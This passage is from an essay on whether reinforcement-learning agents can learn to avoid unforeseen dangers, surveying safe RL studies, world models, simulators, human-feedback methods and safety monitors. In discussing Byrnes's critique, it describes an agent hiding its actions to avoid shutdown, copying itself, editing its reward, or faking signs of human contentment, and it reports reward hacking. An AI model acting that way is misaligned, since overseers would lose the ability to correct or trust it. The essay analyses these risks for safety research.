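The figure of 1,000 maps is a poor guide to current agents, which have larger networks and far more varied training. But the basic pattern has also appeared in more realistic tests where training had little variety. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) examined eight algorithms designed for safety, which maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of expected harm below a limit. They trained each one to recommend insulin doses and meals for a single simulated diabetes patient, then tested it on nine others.

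One of the eight algorithms did badly on every patient. The other seven kept blood sugar in the healthy range for an average of 83% to 89% of the time with the training patient, but only 74% to 78% with the new patients. The two safety targets were more than 80% of the time in range and a clinical risk score below 5. All seven algorithms met both targets with the training patient, but none met either target with the new patients.

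Low blood sugar is as bad for one patient as for another, but the same dose affects patients differently, and the agent could not observe the bodily differences responsible. Training on one patient is an extreme case, and a more varied group might have narrowed the gap. Kwon and colleagues instead added a program that predicts each patient's blood sugar and discourages doses that look dangerous. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised the time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms. But people chose the program's safety thresholds, so the improvement did not come from reward alone.

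*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on maps with obstacles and goals near the centre, then tested them on maps with obstacles and goals farther out. Agents trained with many different limits on harm could also adjust to a given limit on the new maps. This progress on known hazards in new places gives the optimists some support, although a limit on total harm is a weaker standard than never causing a catastrophe.

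Tests of hazards that were missing from training are harder to find, and the clearest recent success came from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. In *EnvTrap* (2026), the language model GPT-5 invented household traps for a robot, such as an object resting in the gap of a drawer so that it falls when the drawer opens. A guard program trained on example responses made every system tested less likely to set off these traps, but the systems also completed fewer tasks in safe rooms. The traps were new arrangements of objects, so they lie somewhere between a known hazard in a new place and a new kind of hazard. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) still lists how to avoid unsafe behavior as an open question for situations where nobody can ethically or practically collect data.

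## What is the case that reward and experience are enough?

Most of the agents that failed on new maps or new patients had trained in very small worlds. Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning expect much better results from richer worlds. They argue that in a world as varied as ours, an agent cannot earn much reward without learning to handle unfamiliar situations.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the argument. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. His co-author Richard Sutton helped found modern RL and won the 2024 Turing Award for it.

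### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that the single goal of getting as much reward as possible can explain all the abilities that make up intelligence. On this view, perception, memory and language need no training goals of their own, because an agent needs them to get reward. A squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry has to tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it hid its nuts and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Silver and colleagues think that even a trivial reward might be enough. To do really well, an agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected would have to understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company.

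The hypothesis is about which abilities reward-maximizing behavior includes, and it leaves open how an agent could learn to behave that way. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop these abilities. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which received a reward of zero until the end of each game and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From these rewards it learned new openings and how to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

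For dangers, the hypothesis is much easier to accept than the conjecture. In a world with cliffs, the policy with the highest reward keeps away from the edge, but it doesn't follow that a learner will find this policy before it falls. Silver and colleagues argue that a learning agent must ultimately acquire any ability that its environment "repeatedly" demands. An agent needs food every day, and if it searches badly today it can search better tomorrow. Similarly, AlphaZero could keep learning however many games it lost. But an agent can't try again after a fatal fall.

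Silver and colleagues recognise part of this problem. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so it needs innate knowledge, which by definition "cannot be acquired from experience". In animals this knowledge comes from evolution, and in artificial agents a designer has to provide it. They also note that we can think of evolution itself as maximising a reward, reproductive success. But then the learner is the whole population, which learned about lions through the deaths of individual gazelles. They expect learned knowledge to matter more and innate knowledge less as environments become richer and lives longer. That is plausible for knowledge in general, but an agent that lives longer also has more time to meet something deadly.

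### Generalization and imitation

Silver and colleagues prefer to think of a single agent in one long stream of experience, rather than separate training and test tasks. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day. It may also get injured, live through a drought or face an invasive species. It would starve if it could only repeat what had worked in an identical situation, so high reward in such a world requires generalization.

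The XLand agents, which did well at games they had never played, fit this argument. However, the argument mainly gives us reason to expect skill at kinds of novelty that keep coming up. An animal that has tried a hundred kinds of tree has practised dealing with new trees, and each bad guess did it little harm, but it has had no such practice when it first meets a fruit that kills in one bite.

Silver and colleagues argue that reward can also produce imitation. In machine learning, imitation usually means behavioral cloning, in which a system learns to reproduce a teacher's recorded actions. They mean something broader, like a baby learning by watching its mother. The baby has no record of her muscle movements and has to work out how her body corresponds to its own. It may copy her choice of food but not the way she moves her arm, and some of the people it watches may be doing things it should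 avoid. An agent that learns from others this way gets more reward, so reward could drive it to do so. They make the same argument for language, since an agent that understands a warning of danger can avoid a penalty.

An agent might learn from reward alone to avoid a kind of hazard it has never met. Suppose the agent has no language and lives among people. Someone says "danger" before it touches a hot stove, and again before it steps on ice and before it disturbs a wasps' nest. Each time it carries on and loses 5 points. After enough of these episodes, carrying on after the word "danger" has a lower estimated value than stopping. When the agent later reaches for its first high-voltage cable and someone says "danger", it stops.

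This seems mechanically possible, and it is probably the most promising way for reward to protect an agent from something it has never met. But the agent needs survivable hazards to practise on, and it has to connect the penalties with the word instead of, say, the speaker's raised arm. Most importantly, somebody nearby has to know about the cable.

### One number for every kind of harm

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximizing reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to the form of the reward, which Silver and colleagues take to be a scalar, or single number. Even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, they consider the risk of unsafe or unethical behavior unacceptable.

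When reward is a single number, a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. If a catastrophe subtracts a million points, an agent that maximizes its expected reward will accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for any gain of more than one point. A larger penalty raises the gain needed to justify that risk, but a large enough gain will still justify it. A designer might prefer the agent to compare the risks of catastrophe first and consider other rewards only to break a tie. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar reward cannot represent this kind of ranking, called a lexicographic ordering.

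Adding up weighted scores can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies to choose from. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the third scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so the robot will never choose the third policy even if its owner likes it best.

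Vamplew and colleagues propose a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective. The agent can then keep learning about all of them, including those that don't matter at the moment. If the robot's owner suddenly starts to care about splashing pedestrians, a robot that has kept a separate record of splashes can change its route almost at once, whereas one that has observed only a total can't tell how much of it came from splashing.

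Silver and colleagues argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of goals and aversion to risk, and that this is enough for the general problem. They are partly right. If an agent has a finite number of policies to choose from, a large enough penalty on risk ranks them in the same order as the dictionary rule, which compares risk first and uses the other rewards only to break ties. The dictionary rule can also make an agent useless, because a robot that follows it will stay on its charger if leaving adds any risk. A vector is a better way to weigh harms that somebody has listed, but it does little for a new kind of hazard, because the designer can't give a separate number to a harm that nobody has thought of.

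### Rewards that come from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turn the general hypothesis into a program for building agents. They expect AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience, because good human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. Their example, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through RL with a proof checker. It is therefore not a case of RL from scratch. Future agents would also have streams of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's language models mostly have short conversations.

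Silver and Sutton want these agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure the results of an agent's actions. A health assistant, for instance, might get its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. At present, a human expert often judges an AI system's answer before anyone has acted on it, such as by rating a cake recipe. A grounded reward would instead depend on whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. The agent can then discover good strategies that the expert would have marked down, and presumably also dangers that the expert overlooked.

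The drawback of grounded reward is that it comes only after the agent's advice has been acted on. If the recipe includes a poisonous mushroom, an expert can reject it before anyone bakes the cake, while the grounded reward arrives after somebody has eaten it. Silver and Sutton criticise human prejudgement for limiting what an agent can achieve, but it can prevent irreversible mistakes.

They suggest making the reward function adjustable, because a single measurement like heart rate doesn't capture everything a user wants. The function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the network combines the signals. The agent learns to maximize the current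 reward, while the system learns to adjust that reward to please the user. They argue that a small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

### The claimed safety benefits

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They weigh three benefits against these risks. The most detailed reply is *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025). Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

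An agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes that a fixed system may not notice, such as failed hardware or a pandemic that has changed how people live. It could also notice that its behavior is causing people concern or distress, and stop. This could help with some new hazards, because people often look alarmed before the worst happens. But someone has to see the danger coming, and the agent has to care about the alarm for the right reason. Byrnes objects that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress can also earn the reward by controlling the signs, for example by forcing people to look happy. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps on a counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker.

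Silver and Sutton also argue that people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton argue that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other, and add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

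Byrnes accepts that developers now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time, then to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as one more obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it is doing until nobody can switch it off. He adds that being able to choose among reward functions does not help if they all lead to dangerous behavior. Whether a reward function leads to dangerous behavior depends on how capable the agent is. A bad fitness reward in a weak agent produces bad advice, which the user can ignore.

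Byrnes's argument about timing applies more widely. He considers actor-critic agents, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic serves as the value function. When such an agent thinks of a new plan, it has to rely on the value function, because the plan hasn't happened yet and so hasn't produced any reward. Training brings the value function close to the reward in situations the agent has already met, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which an inventive agent will often get into. The reward corrects the value function's estimate for next time, but only after the agent has carried out the plan.

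This is what happened to the toy agent that gave green acid a value of zero. For most mistakes, a correction next time is good enough. It would come too late for some plans, such as Byrnes's examples of an agent copying itself onto other computers or editing its own reward function. The user feedback that Silver and Sutton propose also arrives after the agent has acted, so it does not solve this problem unless the harm builds up slowly enough for people to object partway through.

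The remaining benefit is that physical experience takes time. Drug trials, for example, can't be finished overnight, and Silver and Sutton think such delays may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. This would give people time to notice problems, but it doesn't teach the agent anything about danger. The limit is also weak where an agent can gain experience quickly, as AlphaProof did by generating 100 million proofs.

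### Avoiding a drug without trying it

Byrnes's clearest example of values that differ from rewards is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. He describes the brain as running an RL algorithm whose reward function would count taking the drug as good, but whose learned value function counts it as bad and determines the choice. Some people even change the reward to match their values. A person with an alcohol addiction, for example, may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

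Byrnes uses the example of people who refuse a drug they have never taken to warn programmers that they can't be sure what values an agent will learn from the reward function they write. Because these people avoid a danger they haven't experienced, the example might also seem to show that RL can teach an agent to do the same. Trial and error with the drug can't have taught them to refuse it, since they have never taken it. It would have taught them the opposite at first, because the first dose feels good and the harm comes later.

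People refuse the drug because others have told them about addiction or because they have seen what it did to somebody. Byrnes does not discuss where this knowledge came from, but the example depends on it. People have also learned from their own experience to value their health, friends and work, and a warning connects the drug to losing all of these. A person who had never heard of the drug would have little reason to refuse it, apart from a general caution about strange pills, which is itself something parents teach. Even with the warning, some people take the drug.

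So the example supports the claim that learned values can keep an agent away from a danger it has never encountered, but it does not show that an agent could have learned those values and the relevant facts from its own rewards alone.

### Sutton on learning from others

Sutton thinks other people play a much smaller part in learning. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that children begin by imitating, he replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of the right movement to copy, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. In his view, animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and imitation is not a basic animal learning process.

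Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so it doesn't poison them. Nobody could reason out all these steps alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but that this copying was "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Knowing how to prepare the meat may well be a small part of everything a hunter knows, most of which concerns how to walk, balance and throw. But we can learn little about its importance for safety from its size, since a child who learns everything else could die at the first meal. Earlier generations presumably found out about the poison by trial and error, and some people must have been harmed.

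Sutton describes a machine version of this kind of inheritance. A human child has to start from the beginning, but new digital agents could start as copies of one that has already learned about the world. He thinks this would be far more important than learning from people. Fewer agents would have to be harmed to learn about a danger. If a thousand robots share what they observe and one falls into lava, the other 999 can learn from it. Losing one robot might be acceptable, but if the robots learn from an accident that kills a pedestrian, they have learned too late to prevent a catastrophe.

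He also allows that people can give an RL agent prior knowledge about the right thing to do. He counts it as knowledge because the agent can check it against what happens. This is sensible for a tip about where to find food, but an agent that checks a warning about lava by stepping into it suffers the harm the warning was meant to prevent. It would have to check indirectly, perhaps by finding out whether the same person's other warnings were right.

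Sutton is more pessimistic about generalization than many critics of RL. "We don't have any methods that are good at that," he told Patel. He argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems but doesn't favor solutions that also work elsewhere. The CoinRun agents, which learned to run right instead of getting the coin, illustrate the problem. When a system does generalize well, Sutton says, it is because researchers tinkered until it did. He overstates his case when he says that we see no transfer anywhere, since the XLand agents showed some, though the people who designed their training had a large part in that result.

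### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both men started companies to pursue these ideas. In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes as focusing on learning from experience instead of large data sets. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders called synthetic data "a big mistake". They reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world while it acts.

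That is a good argument for agents that never stop learning. It is also a reason to doubt that a simulator can expose an agent to every danger beforehand, so the agent would have to discover some dangers in the real world. Sutton said on the same podcast that catastrophic forgetting, the problem behind the repeated deaths in the hill game, is "totally curable". A cure would help an agent remember dangers it has already met.

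Sutton's plan for such an agent is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The abstract of his talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, lists learning how to generalize among the things AI still needs. Every weight in OaK's network has its own learning rate, which the system keeps adjusting according to how well its learning carries over to new data. This could make an agent steadily better at generalizing in ways that its experience can test. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said at a conference in July that people should let agents discover the world's regularities for themselves instead of building them in. He also said that nobody can implement OaK yet and that general intelligence may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

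A more practical project is the "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, run by a Chinese company and Openmind, a non-profit research institute where Sutton also works. He told Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that ordinary robots break too easily to learn by trial and error, so the project is developing robots that can survive months of it, much as small children spend years learning to walk and grasp. Tougher robots can survive and learn from some mistakes that would otherwise destroy them. But toughness protects only the robot, which may do more damage to whatever it runs into.

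Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round to date. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

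This is RL from scratch on a huge scale, and it could eventually be the best test of the strict version of the claim. The 2026 announcements are about aims, money and computers, so they aren't yet evidence for either side.

### Is a teacher part of the environment?

Huang and Lin also write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world and decide which hazards it contains, which of them give a warning and how large a penalty each one carries. A designer who adds mild shocks before fatal ones has taught the agent something about electricity, even though the agent has never read anything or copied anyone. Without the mild shocks, the same agent would have had to learn this from the fatal ones.

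Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that although a dog learns entirely from experience, human interaction is part of that experience. In another footnote, they note that the reward-is-enough hypothesis may include environments with people in them and rewards based on human feedback. Sutton also agreed with Patel that we try to teach children general principles. If all this counts as RL alone, then a parent is just another part of the environment, and a shouted warning is an observation.

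Even then, the agent needs a reason to act on what it learns from others. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man queue and get ice cream learns what the queue leads to, but will join it only if they already want ice cream. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in with others. An RL agent lacks this wish unless someone writes it into the reward, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that yet. By the same reasoning, an agent that watches a person get an electric shock from a cable learns that the cable gives shocks. It will avoid touching the cable if it already avoids shocks, but it will keep the cable away from other people only if its values include avoiding harm to them.

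Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether learning from other people counts as RL alone. If it does, reward might be enough to make an agent seek out and use what people know about a danger, as the agent that learned to stop at the word "danger" did, though the knowledge about the cable still came from someone else. If it doesn't, the agent has to get that knowledge from its own experience, its designers or other agents. Its own experience comes too late if the danger kills without warning.

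## Can an agent learn about a danger without acting on it?

An agent can learn from an accident without having one in the real world. It can crash in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, or use a model of the world to predict the crash and choose another action. Both methods stay close to RL because the agent still learns from the results of actions, though some are simulated or predicted.

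### Crashing in a simulator

An agent can drive badly while training in a simulator because the simulation can always be restarted. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one driving agent's collision rate reached 0.85 to 0.95 during simulated training, which would be unacceptable on a real road. What the agent learns in simulation then has to carry over to real roads.

The real world looks different from a simulator, so Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, separated learning to drive from learning to interpret camera images. They first used RL to train a small network in a simplified simulator that gave it the exact positions of the road and everything on it. Copies of the network controlled all the road users, which is called self-play. The reward included terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort, with randomly varied weights, so some copies drove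 cautiously and others aggressively. A larger network then learned to plan the same paths from crude computer-drawn images. Finally, the researchers used pairs of simulated and real images to retrain only the part of the larger network that processes images.

They tested this network in HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator. It scored an average of 38.5 for driving, compared with 35.7 for a planner of the same design that had learned from recorded human driving. In the most difficult scenarios it scored lower than that planner, 21.6 against 32.5, and both planners covered only about half of their routes on average. This is impressive for an agent that learned to drive without human examples, but it is far from human reliability. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for people driving in San Francisco, which it treats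 as a difficult place to drive.

HUGSIM is still a simulator. *TerraZero* (2026) describes driving agents that trained from scratch without demonstrations and coped with new cities in simulation, but it leaves tests on physical vehicles to future work.

### Hazards the simulator does not contain

In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles are boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. An agent would not learn about fallen power lines there, however long it drove, unless a designer who already knew about them had put them in.

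The designer doesn't have to foresee every accident, though. Two aggressive drivers and a cyclist may meet in a way nobody planned, and Rowe and colleagues point out that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that are extremely rare in records of human driving. An agent can therefore learn in a simulator about unforeseen combinations of things its builders included. These include many traffic accidents, but not hazards whose causes the builders left out.

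People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues consider tasks that involve people the most safety-critical, and they doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many of them. People change strategy in response to what an AI system does, and simulating that kind of reasoning would solve a major open problem in AI. Self-play avoids the problem by filling the simulated road with copies of the agent. Two copies might learn to pass safely within centimetres of each other at full speed, but doing the same with a human driver who swerves could cause a crash. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for humanlike driving, based on a model of how people drive.

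### Rejecting an action before trying it

A model-based agent can learn the rules of a simulator from data instead of relying on a designer to write them. Researchers call the result a world model, and Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a good world model by exploring only safe regions, then recognise catastrophic actions without trying them. They compare this to chemists, who avoid certain chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to.

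Suppose a delivery robot has learned how objects fall by rolling off low kerbs. It is at the edge of a loading dock 1.2 metres high, which it has never driven off. Its world model predicts that half a second after going over the edge, it will hit the ground at almost 5 metres per second. A separate reward model scores this impact at −50, and the shorter route earns 2 points, so driving off the dock scores −48 in total. The longer route by the ramp scores −1, so the robot takes the ramp.

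The robot needed to know how things fall and that hard impacts are bad. Chemists have both kinds of knowledge too. They can predict what a new substance would do to the body because it resembles others whose effects they know, and they learned some of those effects from cases where people were poisoned. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think an agent can avoid new dangers that work in familiar ways, but less reason to think so if its safe experience contains nothing like the danger.

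An agent can also gain the two kinds of knowledge at different times. In *InDRiVE* (2025), a simulated car first learned a world model without any reward. After 10,000 more steps with a reward for avoiding collisions, it succeeded about 96% of the time in the town where it had trained and 95% in a new one. So an agent with a good world model may need fairly little experience of penalties, although this one could gain that experience harmlessly in simulation.

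*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a world model to a robot arm. The arm's policy had already learned from images, text and demonstrations, so this is reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. For each planned movement, a video model predicts what the camera would show. From the predicted images, one network estimates progress on the task and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle. The policy then learns from these estimates without moving the real arm.

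In simulated tests with obstacles in new positions, the robot finished 49.6% of its tasks without a collision, up from 43.4% before RL. The best competing method, which used RL without a world model, reached 49.5%. On five real tasks, SafeDojo reached 70%, the best result of the methods compared, though from a modest number of trials. None of the collisions in the training data came from the real robot, but 750 for each group of four tasks came from a conventional simulator, so the system did not learn what a collision was from safe experience alone.

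### When the prediction is wrong

A world model may be accurate only for situations like those in its data. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the researchers had expected that practising on varied sequences from a world model would prepare an agent for new opponents. An agent that had trained against a single opponent beat that opponent 14.5 to 0.1 on average, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent trained with self-play.

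The same weakness can cause accidents. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied safety filters, which check each action before the agent takes it. A filter gives the predicted next state a safety value, and a value below zero means the agent will fail whatever it does. If the value is below a small positive threshold, a cautious backup policy takes over. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car moved farther at each step than the model predicted, and the existing filters intervened too late to prevent a crash.

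One of those filters, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), also rejects an action if several networks' predictions of the result differ too much. An agent could use the same difference as a signal to ask for help. But in the slippery zone, the predictions stayed similar until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from drives on normal ground, so they made much the same mistake.

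Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. After large errors, it checks a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. If recent predictions have been accurate, the filter allows the action. If they have been poor, the wider range might include a state with a value of −0.1, in which case the backup policy would take over. In the slippery zone, the backup policy took over early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

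They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. But the filter can prevent an accident only if a prediction proves wrong early enough for it to react. It would get that warning from a car that starts to slide ten metres from a wall, but not from a floor that looks solid and collapses at the first step.

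### Asking people to judge imagined accidents

Even a perfect prediction won't help an agent avoid danger unless the agent knows that the predicted result is bad. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) get this judgement from people before the agent acts. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a world model to predict the next state, using recordings of behavior in the environment. It then uses the world model to generate hypothetical sequences of behavior. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from these labels. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and the agent uses the two models to plan real actions only after that.

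Random sequences would waste much of the person's time, so the program searches for those that maximize

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the sequence according to the world model)

A high λ keeps the sequences realistic, while a low λ allows strange but informative ones. The program generates a sequence for each of four kinds of useful behavior: the kind whose reward is most uncertain, the kind with the highest predicted reward, the kind with the lowest, and the kind unlike anything the person has labelled so far. Sequences with a high predicted reward can expose mistakes in the reward model before an agent exploits them, and sequences with a low predicted reward add accidents that would otherwise be rare in the data. In DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, the sequence with the lowest predicted reward in a car-racing game showed the car leaving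 the road as fast as it could.

In the first experiments, a program stood in for the person. One task was to cross a map to a goal without entering a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that received labels only for places they had visited recognised no unsafe states and failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, whereas ReQueST could ask about any point on the map. The result still shows that an agent can avoid a trap it has never touched if somebody labels the trap for it.

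In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. People spent another 10 hours judging predicted videos by drawing a curve that showed how good or bad each moment was. To plan, the agent generated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again.

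This agent ate two apples on average. A model-free agent learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained the models with new human judgements. The agent was about as safe as before. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the chemist's case. But the contractors had instructions to give negative scores near the edge, so the agent could learn to keep its distance without being able to predict a fall. Keeping a distance works when a danger has a visible border, but it works less well for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

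Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, also recommend including some controlled failures in the data. A person drives a car inside a world model, which is a learned simulator, for about five minutes and makes mistakes on purpose, then compares pairs of clips and says whether each is safe. Before deployment, the resulting agent never drove on grass outside the simulator, while an ordinary RL agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on it. However, the researchers had first recorded 600 games for the world model, sometimes driving unsafely on purpose.

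What the reward model learns from people's judgements also has to carry over to new situations. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the grass or the road, the car still drove well, but when they changed both, it drove much worse. They think the reward model had learned that grey is good and green is bad. If so, it had learned the wrong rule from correct judgements of the clips, much as the CoinRun agents did from correct rewards.

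ReQueST also assumes that people can recognise danger when they see it. That is reasonable for a cliff, but a video of a robot mixing two clear liquids might look harmless to anyone who isn't a chemist. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as AI systems improve, because a capable system might tamper with its reward in ways that people watching the predicted video would not notice.

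## What can be built in before learning starts?

With ReQueST, people judge a danger when a program shows it to them. People can also apply what they know before the agent starts learning, by limiting what it can do. Designers first wrote these limits by hand. Later, researchers extracted them from tasks the agent had already learned, or produced them by simulated evolution.

### Limits written by hand

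In 1993, Singh, Barto and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, trained a simulated robot to cross two rooms and a corridor as fast as possible without touching the walls. An RL agent would normally learn which way to accelerate at each moment, and would try many accelerations that end in a wall. Singh and colleagues instead gave the robot two finished controllers, both of which lead to the goal. Near a wall, one steers directly away from it and the other steers along it. The agent learned only how to mix them at each point:

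movement = (1 − k) × (movement away from the wall) + k × (movement along the wall)

The mixing number k must be between 0 and 1, and no value in that range steers the robot into the wall. At 0.75, for example, the robot moves mostly along the wall and slightly away from it. If a robot could change its speed and direction instantly, every policy available to the agent would reach the goal without a collision. The simulated robot had a maximum acceleration, so the method reduced the risk of collision but did not remove it.

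The agent learned to reach the goal faster than either controller did alone. Another agent, which chose its own accelerations, needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the first achieved in 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times.

Other methods let the agent propose any action but check the action before the agent takes it. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that does this from images. An object detector finds the dangerous objects, and a program called a monitor works out whether the proposed action is safe given their positions. If it isn't, the system picks a safe action at random instead. Some filters learn what to block from a human overseer, but this monitor follows a fixed rule. Its designers write equations for how the agent and the hazards move, and a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical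 proofs, confirms that an agent that obeys the rule can never reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and can change its acceleration only every t seconds. It may choose an acceleration a only if it could still stop in time afterwards, so the wall has to be farther away than

vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b + ε

Here v is the robot's speed, b is how hard it can brake and ε is the largest error the detector can make. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before its next decision, and the third gives its braking distance. For example, a robot might travel at 2 metres per second, make a decision every half second, brake at 2 metres per second squared and have a detector error of up to 10 cm. It then needs about 2.8 metres of clearance to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, but only 2.1 metres to keep a steady speed. If the detector puts the wall 2.5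 metres away, the monitor blocks the acceleration but lets the robot keep its speed.

In four simulated tasks, an ordinary RL agent took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while an agent with the monitor took none. In one task the reward was wrong. The agent earned points for cleaning up messes, and new messes appeared whenever it hit an obstacle, so it could earn more points by hitting obstacles. The monitor still prevented these collisions because it doesn't use the reward.

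The proof holds only if the equations describe the world correctly and the detector finds every dangerous object. On Cao and Bansal's slippery ground, the equations would have been wrong. An unlisted hazard is a worse problem, because the monitor has no information about it. In one task the agent had to collect Xs and avoid Os, and the detector located only the agent and the Os. If there had been a third, dangerous symbol, the monitor would have let the agent step on it. The agent could see the whole image, but it would have had to learn from the penalty that the new symbol was dangerous.

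Some limits cover hazards that nobody listed, because they restrict the agent's own behavior and don't depend on recognising anything. Making a robot arm too weak to break a finger protects fingers even if its designers never expected any near it. The arm could still cause harm that takes little force, such as knocking over a candle. Designers could also permit only actions that they have proved safe. The robot would then stop whenever it met something unfamiliar, but stopping is not always safe.

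### Priors from earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned several tasks in one place can work out some limits without a designer listing them. Karimpanal and colleagues look for actions that were bad in every task, such as walking into a wall, rather than an action like turning left, which is bad only for some destinations.

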